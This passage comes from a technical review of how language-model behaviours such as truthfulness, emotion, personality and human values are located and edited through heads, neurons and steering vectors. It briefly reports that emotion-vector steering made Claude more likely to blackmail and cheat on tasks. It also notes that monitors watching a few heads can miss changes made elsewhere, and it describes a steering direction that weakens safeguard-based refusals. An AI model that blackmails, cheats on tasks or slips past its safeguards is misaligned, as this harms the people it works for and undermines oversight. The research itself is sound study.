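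This edit is less local than it sounds, because a · o depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Even when the edited head is uninformative, the strength of the edit can depend on information from the other heads. Wang and Veitch note that a constant strength is possible, but they wanted to get as close as possible to the best edit.

To set an upper limit, they ran the same training without restricting it to particular heads. They describe this as fine-tuning the full model, though it only adds a rank-1 adapter to the attention output matrix in each layer. The model trained this way gave truthful and informative answers far more often than the model with the simple edit. Optimised edits at the 16 probed heads did about as well as this upper limit, which would normally be the best possible evidence for localisation. But optimised edits at the random sets of heads, which had looked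 useless before, were often just as good.

Editing 16 heads may give so much freedom that an edit to any 16 would work. Wang and Veitch therefore sampled 24 heads and optimised an edit at each one alone. Five matched the upper limit, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. If that rate held across the model, around 200 heads could each be identified as the place where truthfulness is located.

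The likely explanation is that all heads write to the same residual stream, so a trained vector can work at any head from which later layers can turn it into truthful answers. The head's normal function may hardly matter.

Edits at the probed heads did slightly better than edits at random ones on one measure, which compared the probabilities of fixed true and false answers instead of letting the model write. The probed heads may therefore have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, though Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence either.

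This evidence comes from one old model and one behaviour, and the training and test questions came from the same set of 817. The edits may have taught a cautious style of answering that suits TruthfulQA, and that style could be easier to produce by editing arbitrary parts of the model than truthfulness in general. Even so, one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit does not by itself prove that the right place was found. Researchers have also run random-component controls for emotional tone and for political fine-tuning, and the Alpaca result is a reason to check how well editing the random components worked in those studies.

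### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Research on factual knowledge had already found that the place where a fact seems to be stored is not always the best place to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and measured two things for each fact at a range of layers.

One was the tracing effect, a form of denoising. The researchers added noise to the tokens for the subject, such as "Paris", so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers and measured what fraction of the lost probability came back. The other was how well an edit to the MLP weights at that layer made the model give a chosen false answer:

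edit success = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If the false answer had a probability of 0.10 before the edit and 0.91 afterwards, the score would be 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9.

Edit success generally did not rise with the tracing effect, as would be expected if the best place to edit a fact were the place where the model stores it. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

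The edits may have worked too well to show a relationship. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much of the variation unexplained, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link appeared in a task that closely imitates tracing, where the edit has to make the model produce the right answer from a noised prompt.

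Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. Tracing identifies where the information is during a normal run, but this turns out to be a different question from where to intervene. They don't dismiss tracing, since it helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and edits work better on average at that token than at other tokens.

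*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports a more mixed result. Masked diffusion models start with the whole answer hidden and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo located facts in two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, by tracing, by gradient attribution and by setting MLP outputs to zero. The three methods agreed closely on which layers mattered. Park and Jo then tried a four-layer edit at different depths in each model and recorded where it worked best.

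In LLaDA, edits worked better in layers where the tracing effect was stronger, with a rank correlation of .98. In Dream, the correlation was only .33. The three ways of locating facts agreed as well in Dream as in LLaDA, but edits continued to work in Dream's later layers, where the tracing effect had faded.

The .98 does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages for each layer, whereas they compared individual facts. Facts in general may be easiest to edit in the early-to-middle layers, even if tracing one fact does not help to edit it. Someone deciding which layers to train mainly needs the average, but the result from Dream shows that even the average can mislead. Park and Jo chose their layers by trying the edits directly.

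They also provide an example of an edit that failed in a suitable place. In LLaDA, edits succeeded 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% of the time when it was four. The researchers then edited the same layers but included half-filled answers in the optimisation, since the model passes through such states as it writes. Success on four-token answers rose to 73%, whereas extra optimisation steps without the half-filled answers raised it to only 39%. A researcher who had stopped at 27% might have wrongly concluded that longer facts are stored elsewhere.

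### Pushing a single neuron

A neuron offers less freedom than a head, because its output vector is fixed and only the strength can vary. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studies what happens as that strength increases. The intervention adds t times the neuron's output vector v to the residual stream r. Later layers rescale the residual stream before they read it, which removes its length and keeps its direction, so the size of the push matters only relative to what is already there:

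g = t|v| / |r|

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the new residual stream and v. The formula assumes that v starts out roughly at right angles to r, which Liu found is true of most neurons. When the push is as long as the residual stream, g is 1 and the alignment is about 0.71.

A weak push does nothing, a stronger one changes the behaviour, and one that is too strong reduces the text to repetition or nonsense. Liu calls the range of strengths that change the behaviour without ruining the text a control window. In Qwen3-4B, another of Alibaba's small models, pushing one neuron in layer 25 switches the answers from English to Chinese at an alignment of about 0.32, and the text collapses at about 0.84. These values correspond to pushes roughly a third as long as the residual stream and one and a half times as long. Within this window the neuron switched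 the language on all 12 test prompts, and it still did so when the prompt told the model to answer only in English.

Another neuron, in layer 8 of Qwen3.5-2B, controls how the model frames a task. At an alignment of about 0.6, it made the model declare every simple sum, such as 46 + 84, mathematically impossible. A third, in Llama-3.1-8B, had no effect when Liu set its activation to 10, but made the answers follow a fixed template at 30 and 80. If Liu had tested it only at 10, it would have seemed not to control framing.

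Here, unlike in Alpaca, random edits did not work. Liu pushed ten random neurons in the same layer as the language neuron, matched for how large a push they needed relative to the residual stream, and the answers remained in fluent English. This is consistent with the results on heads, because Wang and Veitch trained a new vector for every random head, while each of these neurons could push only along its existing output vector. The control shows that the language neuron's output vector is unusual, but a trained vector elsewhere in the model might switch the language just as well. With only ten neurons tested, the 95% confidence interval also allows for up to 28% of the layer's neurons having the same effect.

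The push is also much larger than what such a neuron normally contributes, since the alignment is close to zero for most neurons before the intervention. The experiment is therefore little evidence of whether the model uses this neuron when it chooses a language by itself. Gradient attribution would not have helped find the neuron, because it ranks in the bottom few percent by gradient and has an effect only when the push is large.

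Liu's paper is a single-author preprint, and its broader theory needs independent testing. The language and framing results are easier to trust than most, because anyone can check whether an answer is in Chinese or the model refuses to add two numbers.

### Four claims about a component

To say that a behaviour is located in a component can mean any of four things, each of which requires its own test: that the component carries information about the behaviour, that the behaviour depends on it, that it is enough to produce the behaviour, or that it is a better place than others to change the behaviour.

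| Claim | Test that supports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about the behaviour | A probe reads the behaviour from the component on held-out data, better than luck would allow | Later layers may ignore the information |
| The behaviour needs it | Ablation or noising weakens the behaviour, and the same intervention on random components does not | Backup components can hide the effect |
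| It is enough to produce the behaviour | Denoising or steering at this component alone produces the behaviour | Many other components may also be enough |
| It is a better place to change the behaviour | The best edit here beats the best edits elsewhere, with the same number of components and the same effort | The answer may differ for another kind of edit |

The 16 probed heads in Alpaca carried information about truthfulness, and optimised edits to them were enough to make the model more truthful. The simple edit worked better on these heads than on random ones, but the optimised edit often worked no better. The experiments didn't test whether the model needs these heads, which would have required switching them off.

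"Enough" also has a stronger and a weaker sense. Successful denoising suggests that what the component normally carries can produce the behaviour, because the model itself produced the activation used. Success with a trained vector supports only the weaker claim that something inserted at the component can produce the behaviour, since the vector may contain information that the component never carries in ordinary use. For example, training might find a vector that produces warm replies through a head that normally tracks punctuation. The company could use that vector, but would not learn from it why the original model was warm or cold.

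There are also other cases where one of these claims is true and another is false. The model may not need a head that carries the information if a backup head can take over. The best neuron to adjust for a warmer tone could be one that is almost never active in ordinary conversations.

### What localisation can still offer

Customisation depends mostly on whether some places are better to edit than others, and researchers can often test this without locating anything first. Han and colleagues, for example, tried their value vectors at every layer. Trying 32 layers is easy, but trying every head or neuron is not, so a method that produces a short list of candidates saves a lot of work. Liu found candidate neurons by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, then tested their effects at different strengths.

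Localisation also helps when the edit has to be simple. In Alpaca, the difference-in-means vector worked at the probed heads and usually did nothing at random ones. A company that wants to steer a model without training anything would benefit from knowing where such a vector will work, even if a trained vector would work in many other places.

Monitoring requires much more. A company might want to watch a few heads and be warned if its assistant becomes less truthful. Wang and Veitch point out that this works only if the behaviour cannot change without involving those heads. Their edits at unrelated heads changed it, so a monitor on the 16 probed heads could easily miss a change made elsewhere.

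Side effects may be the best remaining reason to choose carefully where to edit. The main score in the Alpaca experiments covers truth and informativeness, but not tone, political stance or readiness to agree with the user. Edits to two different heads could make answers equally truthful but have very different side effects. To test this, researchers would have to optimise edits at located and random components until both had the same effect on the target behaviour, and then compare their side effects.

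## Tone and character

A company may want its assistant to have a warmer tone. Researchers have mapped the components behind emotional tone in more detail than those behind most other value-relevant behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a direction for each of six emotions in Llama-3.2-3B and ranked the neurons and attention heads that contribute to it. They then had to decide how many components to take from each layer.

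### Assembling an emotion circuit

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block, so there are 56 blocks to choose from. To find out which matter most, the researchers added a small push along the emotion's direction to one block's output and measured the effect at the end of the model:

influence = shift of the final residual stream along the reference direction / size of the push

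The reference direction is the average of the emotion's directions in layers 21 to 25, where they hardly change from one block to the next. If a push of size 2 moves the final residual stream by 3, the block's influence is 1.5.

The researchers set a budget of 560 components, an average of ten per block. They gave every block a minimum share and divided the rest in proportion to each block's influence. Within each block, they took the highest-ranked neurons or heads. Because they chose the total themselves, it does not show how many components an emotion needs. Far fewer probably account for most of the effect, since the impact of ablation levelled off after two to four neurons per layer.

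Circuits for different emotions share few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many heads (0.454). Wang and colleagues conclude that each emotion has its own neurons but all of them depend on common attention pathways. However, the overlap in heads may be mostly chance, because Llama-3.2-3B has only 24 heads per layer, compared with 8,192 neurons. If each circuit takes ten heads from a layer, two random choices would share about four, whereas two random choices of ten neurons would almost never share any. The overlap in neurons is small but well above chance, so the emotions are not fully separate there either. Neurons still look like a better place than heads to change one emotion without changing another, though the researchers didn't test for such side effects.

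### How the circuit compares with an instruction

To produce an emotion, the researchers removed the instruction and shifted the activation of each of the 560 components. The shift was the component's average activation under that emotion minus its average over all six. For example, if a neuron averages 1.5 in angry replies and 0.5 overall, the edit adds 1.0.

They compared this with two simpler methods on 480 new events. One was an instruction such as "Always reply in anger". The other was ordinary steering, which added the emotion's direction to the residual stream in ten middle layers. The figures below are the percentages of replies that a model judged to have the intended emotion, averaged over the six emotions.

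| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 98.96% | 91.7% |
| Steering along the emotion's direction | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Emotion circuit | 99.65% | 66.18% (at double strength) |

In Llama, the circuit works only slightly better than the instruction. Out of 2,880 replies, the circuit missed the intended emotion in 10 and the instruction in 30. The circuit's advantage over steering is larger, but 155 of steering's 253 misses were on surprise. On the other five emotions, steering succeeded about 96% of the time.

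GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply's style matched the target emotion. The researchers checked its labels by hand but report no error rate, and with scores this close to 100%, a few wrong labels could account for the difference between the circuit's score and the instruction's. A yes-or-no label also doesn't measure how strong the emotion was or whether the reply was still helpful, both of which a customer would want to know.

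They also did not judge replies after making the same edit to 560 random components. In their random controls, they measured only movement along the emotion direction. Given Wang and Veitch's results on truthfulness, it would be useful to know whether an optimised edit elsewhere in the model could produce angry text as reliably.

The results in Qwen2.5-7B are much worse. Steering produced happiness and surprise in more than 92% of replies, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust in less than 5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model replied angrily 96% of the time when prompted to. Perhaps the resistance applies only to changes in activations, or perhaps the steering layers and strengths that suited Llama do not suit Qwen.

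The circuit did better than steering in Qwen, at twice the strength used in Llama, but its success depended on the emotion and on what had happened to the user. It produced disgust in every reply but anger in only 18%. It produced sadness in 96% of replies after bad news and 32% after good news. In Llama, the kind of news made almost no difference.

The evidence that the researchers found the right heads is also weaker for Qwen. Switching off one random head in every layer lowered the emotion score by 129 points, while switching off the top-ranked head lowered it by 107 on average. Switching off eight random heads per layer had 63% of the effect of switching off the top eight. The same test gave stronger evidence for the neurons. Switching off 512 random neurons per layer lowered the score by only 42 points, compared with at least 71 for the top two.

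Emotion directions seem to be common in language models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main axis along which the vectors differ correlates with how pleasant the emotion is (up to 0.76 and 0.83).

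These directions may affect more than tone. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* describes how steering Claude with its emotion vectors changed its preferences and made it more likely to blackmail and cheat on tasks. So a company that adds an emotion vector to change its assistant's style should also test the assistant's behaviour.

### Personality neurons

An emotion can last for only one reply, but a company usually wants its model to have a stable character. Most researchers describe character with the Big Five personality traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

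Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons behind each trait in Llama-3-8B. They gave the model a description of, for example, an extraverted or an introverted person and asked it how it would act in various situations, with about 36,000 questions per trait. For each neuron, they calculated

δ = share of tokens on which it is active in extraverted replies − share in introverted replies

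and kept the neuron if the difference was more than 10 percentage points in either direction. This selected around 20,000 neurons per trait.

To make the model more extraverted, they prevented the introversion neurons from going above zero and raised each extraversion neuron by

1.4 × a₉₅ × f(δ), where f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

Here a₉₅ is the activation that the neuron exceeds only 5% of the time. A neuron active on 60% of extraverted tokens and 40% of introverted ones has a δ of 0.2, so the edit raises its activation by about 0.87 × a₉₅. Even a neuron that barely passes the threshold gets an increase of about half of a₉₅. The method therefore pushes thousands of neurons towards the top of their normal range at once.

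ChatGPT rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly the replies expressed each end of a trait, and the researchers added the two ratings. The neuron method averaged 9.43 out of 10, the same as a detailed personality description in the prompt. A prompt with a single adjective scored 8.39, and LoRA fine-tuning scored 9.61. Five people also ranked the replies from five methods. The neuron method, the detailed prompt and fine-tuning nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.27, 2.32 and 2.37.

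Deng and colleagues reported that most scores on tests of general ability declined slightly. When Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the method again in *DPN-LE*, they found much larger losses. Llama-3-8B normally solves 75% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pushing the model towards the high end of a trait lowered its score by 16 points on average, and pushing it towards the low end lowered it by 41. When pushed towards low openness, it solved only 9%.

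Zheng and colleagues suspected that many of the 20,000 neurons had little to do with personality, so they narrowed the selection. For each end of a trait, they gave the model 1,000 prompts, each with a personality description and a question, and recorded every neuron's activation at the end of the prompt. They selected a neuron if the difference between its average activations for the two ends was among the largest 0.5% in its layer and at least 0.8 standard deviations. This left about 710 neurons for each end, a reduction of 97%. The edit multiplies each selected neuron's average difference by a chosen strength, then adds the result to the neuron's activation to move the model towards the high end of the trait, or subtracts it to move the model towards the low end.

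| Method, on Llama-3-8B | Trait score | Fluency | Change in mathematics accuracy, high / low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-adjective prompt | 8.69 | 9.83 | not reported |
| Detailed prompt | 9.35 | 9.90 | not reported |
| Deng and colleagues' neurons | 9.43 | 9.86 | −16.0 / −40.8 points |
| Zheng and colleagues' neurons, strength tuned for each trait | 9.11 | 9.08 | not reported |
| Zheng and colleagues' neurons, strength 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 | −10.3 / −5.1 points |

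The figures are from Zheng and colleagues, who reran the prompts and got slightly different scores from those of Deng and colleagues. Zheng's method had its best trait score and its smaller loss in mathematics at different settings. At the strength used for the mathematics test, its trait score was only 8.02. That is about halfway between the maximum and the score of an unedited model, which is about 6 because a reply that rates high for one end of a trait rates low for the other. The smaller loss in mathematics may therefore be partly due to a smaller change in personality.

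The new method did not protect factual recall better than the old one. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it lost 6 to 8 points on average, compared with 5 to 6 for the old method. A variant that pushes less on neurons with smaller differences lost 4 to 6 points. Its losses in mathematics were also fairly even, at 7 points for the high end and 6 for the low end.

The comparison doesn't include the effect of the prompts on mathematics. Some of the loss in mathematics may come from playing the character, since a person playing someone anxious or careless might also do sums badly. Deng and colleagues noticed that when they activated neuroticism neurons, the model's explanations became anxious and unsure, and its answers got worse. If a prompt for the same character lowers the mathematics score just as much, the loss isn't specific to changing neurons. But if the prompt leaves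 the score unchanged, it is clearly the better method for Llama, where the detailed prompt already matches or beats the new method on trait score and fluency. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the new method scored 8.89 for traits, compared with 8.44 for the one-adjective prompt and 8.19 for the detailed one.

Zheng and colleagues' claim that the 710 neurons are specific to personality is also doubtful. On average across the five traits, 29% of the neurons in layer 12 of Llama passed the test of 0.8 standard deviations. In the researchers' examples, this test removed only 1% to 4% of the neurons that had passed the other test. The method in effect selects the neurons that react most to a personality description, out of thousands that react. The description is in the prompt when the researchers record the activations, so some of these neurons may represent its wording rather than the character that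 the model adopts.

Editing only the strongest neurons seems to help. At a fixed strength of 1, editing 0.5% of neurons gave a trait score of 8.59 and a fluency score of 9.33. Editing 3% raised the trait score only to 8.68 and lowered fluency to 7.78. But the researchers report no comparison with random neurons, so the advantage could come from the size of the edit rather than from which neurons they edited.

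The relevant neurons may also depend on the subject of the conversation. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) counts personality neurons for different topics and finds that their distribution across early, middle and late layers varies by topic. A bank that locates extraversion neurons with questions about parties should therefore check that those neurons have the same effect in a conversation about mortgages.

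### Traits a model shows by default

Before changing an assistant's character, a company needs to know which traits the model already has. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examines 53 traits in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. It uses persona vectors, the value vectors for character traits that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025.

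For each trait, Zeng and colleagues compared replies written under instructions to express it with replies written under instructions not to. They added the resulting vector at several layers and strengths, and gpt-oss-20b rated the trait in the new replies from 0 to 100. They classed a trait as a default if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points, averaged over layers. They classed it as steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. One trait in Qwen3-8B and six in gpt-oss-20b fitted neither group.

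All nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful, collaborative and goal-oriented, were defaults in both models. Most of the eight traits of a good primary school teacher, including patience and gentleness, were also defaults in both. Playfulness was steerable in both. Six of the 17 traits that a therapist might show were defaults in both models, including empathy, trustworthiness and admitting mistakes. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 desirable, including all six defaults.

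The models differed most on 19 general traits, such as sarcasm, optimism and the Big Five. Qwen3-8B showed three of these traits by default and could be steered on 16, while gpt-oss-20b showed seven by default and could be steered on only seven. A persona vector that works on one model may therefore have little effect on another. The best layer also differs, and was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

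Steering worked best on exaggerated and undesirable traits. Exaggeration increased the most in both models, by 42 and 46 points. In gpt-oss-20b, uncritical validation of the user's feelings and choices rose by 35 points and sycophancy by 33, but adding the empathy vector lowered the empathy score by 8. A company that steered gpt-oss-20b to be warmer could much more easily end up with flattery than with more empathy.

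The finding that defaults hardly move follows partly from the definition, because a trait that starts at 90 can't gain more than 10 points. Zeng and colleagues also did not systematically test subtracting the vectors, so their results don't show whether a company could make a model less empathetic or less patient, as it might want for a terse technical assistant.

They also did not add random vectors of the same length for comparison. This matters most for a trait such as hallucination, which gained 39 points in Qwen3-8B, because a strong enough push in any direction might make a model less accurate. gpt-oss-20b also rated its own replies, although its ratings followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's when both scored three traits in a different model.

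### Combining traits

Most companies want more than one trait. The assistant in the running example should be warm and willing to disagree, and a bank might want one that is formal and patient. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) steers the Big Five personality traits through internal features, adjusting one trait at a time. It anticipates changes in the other traits but leaves measuring them to later work.

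Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B by adding both traits' vectors at layer 20, each at the maximum strength. They counted a pair as combining well if both traits stayed at 50 or above and neither scored more than 20 points lower than it had alone.

| Type of pair | Combined well | One trait suppressed the other | Both traits weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 0 | 0 |
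| One default, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Only 64 pairs combined well. In 40 pairs, both traits lost more than 20 points, and all of these paired two steerable traits, such as anger with evil, or evil with sarcasm. When a default trait conflicted with a steerable one, the default usually survived, as expected, since the model expresses its defaults without any steering. A steered trait can therefore fail to appear because an existing one suppresses it.

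Some of the failures may have occurred because the combined push was too strong. Adding two unrelated vectors of equal length produces a vector about 1.4 times as long as either one, and longer still if they point in similar directions. The pairs in which both traits weakened had the most similar vectors on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for pairs that combined well. Liu's experiments with single neurons showed that a push beyond a certain strength ruins the text altogether. Zeng and colleagues tested the pairs only at maximum strength, so many of the 40 might combine better at half strength.

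Other researchers have had more success with selected pairs. *PERSONA* (2026) added vectors for inventiveness and nervousness, which are nearly at right angles. With both vectors, inventiveness scored 87.9 and nervousness 44.8, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 when each vector was used alone. Each vector also made the model slightly more careless, and the researchers could estimate the combined effect by adding the two increases to the baseline. The results for 171 pairs suggest that, at least at high strengths, a company could not generally predict what a mixture would do by measuring each vector separately.

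*BILLY* (2025) also found that merged vectors do not simply add up. When it combined a creative persona with an environmentalist one, the replies kept the environmentalist's argument but expressed it in creative language, and the judges gave more credit for creativity. However, the judges had to divide 100 points between the personas, so a higher score for one always meant a lower score for another.

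One way to reduce interference is to compute the vectors in sequence. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) steers the model with the vector for one trait, then learns the next vector from the resulting activations, which already reflect the earlier changes. Without this sequencing, the model reached the intended combination of traits significantly less often. But each vector depends on those before it, so a company that wanted to change the warmth setting might have to recompute the candour vector too.

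## Human values and moral stance

If a user asks whether to leave a steady job for a year of travel, an assistant could warmly encourage either choice. Its advice depends on how much weight it gives to security and to stimulation. A pension provider might want an assistant that favours security, while a travel company might want one that favours stimulation. Researchers have looked for the model components that control these priorities, mostly with the methods they use for emotion and personality.

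### Neurons for opposite poles of a value

*Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ValueLocate, a method that uses Schwartz's four broad groups of values: openness to change, conservation (which covers security, conformity and tradition), self-enhancement and self-transcendence. GPT-4o wrote 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas and 640 descriptions of people, half of whom hold the values of one group and half of whom reject them. The researchers told GPT-4o not to use a value's name or key words in the descriptions, so a neuron that merely responds to the word "security" should not stand out.

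They gave the model a description, told it to take on that person's outlook, and asked one of the questions. They counted a neuron as active on a prompt if its activations summed to more than zero over the whole text, and calculated

δ = share of prompts on which it is active for people who hold the value − share for people who reject it

They kept the neurons for which δ was at least 3 percentage points in either direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons qualified, most of them around layer 15 of 32. Deng and colleagues had found around 20,000 neurons (about 4%) per personality trait in a model of the same size, with a threshold of 10 points. This difference doesn't mean that values depend on fewer neurons than personality does, because Deng and colleagues counted activations on single tokens. A neuron can easily be active on one token and inactive on the next, whereas its activation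 summed over a whole prompt changes sign much less often.

To strengthen a value, Su and colleagues multiplied the activation of each neuron for that value by 1 + 2δ, an increase of only 10% for a neuron with a δ of 0.05. They also capped the activations of neurons for the opposite pole at zero. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the answers expressed the value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average ratings for the four groups ranged from 4.08 to 4.68, compared with 3.85 to 4.42 for the best of three general methods for selecting neurons.

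The researchers also edited 10 to 50 neurons at a time. Scores rose steadily as they edited more of the located neurons, but hardly changed when they edited the same number of random ones. This comparison is fair only if the random neurons received equally large edits. The multiplier depends on δ, which is close to zero for most neurons, so applying the formula literally would leave a random neuron almost unchanged.

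Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate fluency, coherence, factual accuracy or reasoning. They did use GPT-4o to rate text quality when choosing the 3-point threshold, because editing more neurons made the text worse. Llama-3-8B became much less accurate at mathematics under the personality edits, so a company would need to test for similar losses before using these neurons. They compared their method only with other ways of selecting neurons, not with the obvious alternative of putting the description in the prompt.

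### The same value with and without a prompt

Models also express values when nobody asks them to, and they may use different components when they do. Han and colleagues compared the two cases using their intrinsic vectors, which come from answers to 26,334 real user queries without a value-laden system prompt, and their prompted vectors, which come from answers to the same queries with one.

The two vectors for a value partly overlap, and the researchers separate them in two ways. Suppose the intrinsic vector is (3, 1) and the prompted one is (3, −1). A standard decomposition finds the direction that both have in common, here (1, 0), and the direction in which they differ, here (0, 1). The alternative is to remove from one vector everything that lies along the other:

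remainder = v₁ − [ (v₁ · v₂) / (v₂ · v₂) ] v₂

For the intrinsic vector, the remainder is (3, 1) − 0.8 × (3, −1) = (0.6, 1.8). If adding this remainder to the model still strengthens the value, the intrinsic vector contains something effective that the prompted vector lacks.

The table gives the average rise in the target value's score, across all ten values and five languages, when Han and colleagues added each vector to Qwen2.5-7B.

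| Vector | Questionnaire (six-point scale) | Free answers (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, remainder only | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, remainder only | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The vectors came from English text but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Questionnaire scores rose least in Korean with the intrinsic vector (1.29) and most in Spanish with the prompted vector (2.71). For these results, the researchers set the vectors' strength as high as they could while keeping the drop in MMLU score, a broad measure of knowledge, below 5 points.

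Removing the overlap between the prompted and intrinsic vectors preserves most of the prompted vector's effect on the questionnaire but eliminates most of the intrinsic vector's effect. In free answers, what is left of each vector has about the same weak effect. A possible explanation is that what is left of the prompted vector makes the model more likely to agree with any description it is shown. That would raise questionnaire scores directly but help much less when the model has to compose an answer.

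The part that the two vectors share seems to carry the meaning of the value. Amplifying neurons aligned with it often strengthened the value more than amplifying neurons aligned with only one of the vectors. An automatic description linked some of the shared neurons for security to institutional risk and safety. The ten shared directions also form clusters that broadly match Schwartz's four groups, while the directions in which the vectors differ show no such pattern. (Whether steering with the vectors respects these relations is a separate question.)

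The part unique to the intrinsic vectors makes replies more varied. When Han and colleagues steered with only the part unique to each vector, 40% of the two-word sequences in the replies were distinct with the intrinsic one and 20% with the prompted one. With the full vectors, the figures were 36% and 34%. For achievement, the intrinsic vector often produced words like "work" and "project", while the prompted one produced "achievement", "growth" and "goals". The neurons fit this pattern. Those specific to the intrinsic vector for achievement respond to personal projects, effort and setbacks, while those specific to the prompted vector for security respond to words such as "warning" and "threat".

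Even without steering, replies written with a value prompt were less varied than replies written without one, so steering did not create this difference. The two sets of replies were about the same length.

The prompted vectors differ from the intrinsic ones partly along a direction common to all ten values. This direction seems to represent compliance with instructions, including some that the model's safeguards would normally block. In Han and colleagues' tests on tasks unrelated to values, it made the model better at following instructions about gender in translation, but hardly better at producing strict JSON, a data format that seemed to be beyond the model's abilities. The direction therefore seems to make a model more likely to follow instructions it is already able to carry out, without giving it new skills.

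These results are only indirectly relevant to the choice between training and prompting, because Han and colleagues did not train a model towards any value, and their intrinsic vectors reflect whatever the developer's training had already produced. A company that writes "You value tradition" in a system prompt should expect strong effects and replies that keep mentioning tradition. If it wants the value to show in the advice without the assistant naming it, training on suitable examples looks more promising. But if those examples are generated under a value prompt, they will already have the narrow vocabulary, and the model will probably learn it.

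### Steering only when a value is at stake

A vector added to every token pushes the model towards tradition even when the user's question has nothing to do with values, such as what the boiling point of water is. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes ConVA, a method that limits when the model is steered and how strongly.

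The method starts from short texts in which people act on a value. GPT-4o wrote these, then rewrote each one so that the people act against the value in the same setting. Rewriting made the vocabulary of the two sets much more similar. When GPT-4o wrote the sets independently, 22 of the 25 most frequent words in the texts for security, including "digital" and "financial", were missing from the 25 most frequent words in the texts against it. With rewriting, only 8 were missing. About 100 pairs per value were enough, so the method takes far less work than one that needs 26,334 queries.

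Jin and colleagues then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the value vector. During steering, the classifier's output also measures how strongly an activation already expresses the value.

To decide when to intervene, ConVA uses a gate, a small separate language model trained to detect human values in text. The gate reads the user's message, and if its score is below a threshold, ConVA leaves the main model alone. Otherwise, ConVA adds the smallest push that makes the classifier assign the value a probability of at least P₀:

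push = [ log( P₀ / (1 − P₀) ) − (w · e + b) ] / |w|

Here e is the activation, and w and b are the classifier's weights and constant. Suppose P₀ is 0.9, so that the logarithm is about 2.2, and |w| is 2. If w · e + b is −1, the activation gets a push of 1.6. If it is 1, the push is 0.6, and if it is 3, there is no push, because the activation already expresses the value strongly enough. ConVA repeats this for each token in every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five layers, where edits tended to make the text less fluent.

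Three people rated replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model. On average, they judged that 83% of replies put the target value first with ConVA, compared with 49% with a vector of fixed strength and 38% with a prompt telling the model to play someone who holds that value. Nearly all of ConVA's replies were fluent, compared with 86% of those from the fixed vector. The prompt did much worse than prompts for tone do in newer models, so the model's age may explain part of ConVA's lead. However, Jin and colleagues report that ConVA also had the highest success rate for most values in eight other models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

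ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value. An operator could use it to maintain a value even when a user's instructions conflict with it, which a system prompt can't guarantee.

The effect on other abilities is worrying. On four MMLU subjects, the unmodified model answered 47.6% of questions correctly. With ConVA but no gate it managed only 27.2%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The gate brought the score back to 45.5%. (One of the four subjects, which Jin and colleagues chose as unrelated to values, was business ethics.)

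The gate achieves this by blocking the intervention on questions that seem unrelated to values. It doesn't make the intervention itself less harmful. If a customer of the pension provider asks a question that involves both security and arithmetic, the gate should open, and the model might then calculate about as badly as it did without a gate. For most companies, a test on mixed questions like this would be more useful than one on astronomy.

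### Moral foundations

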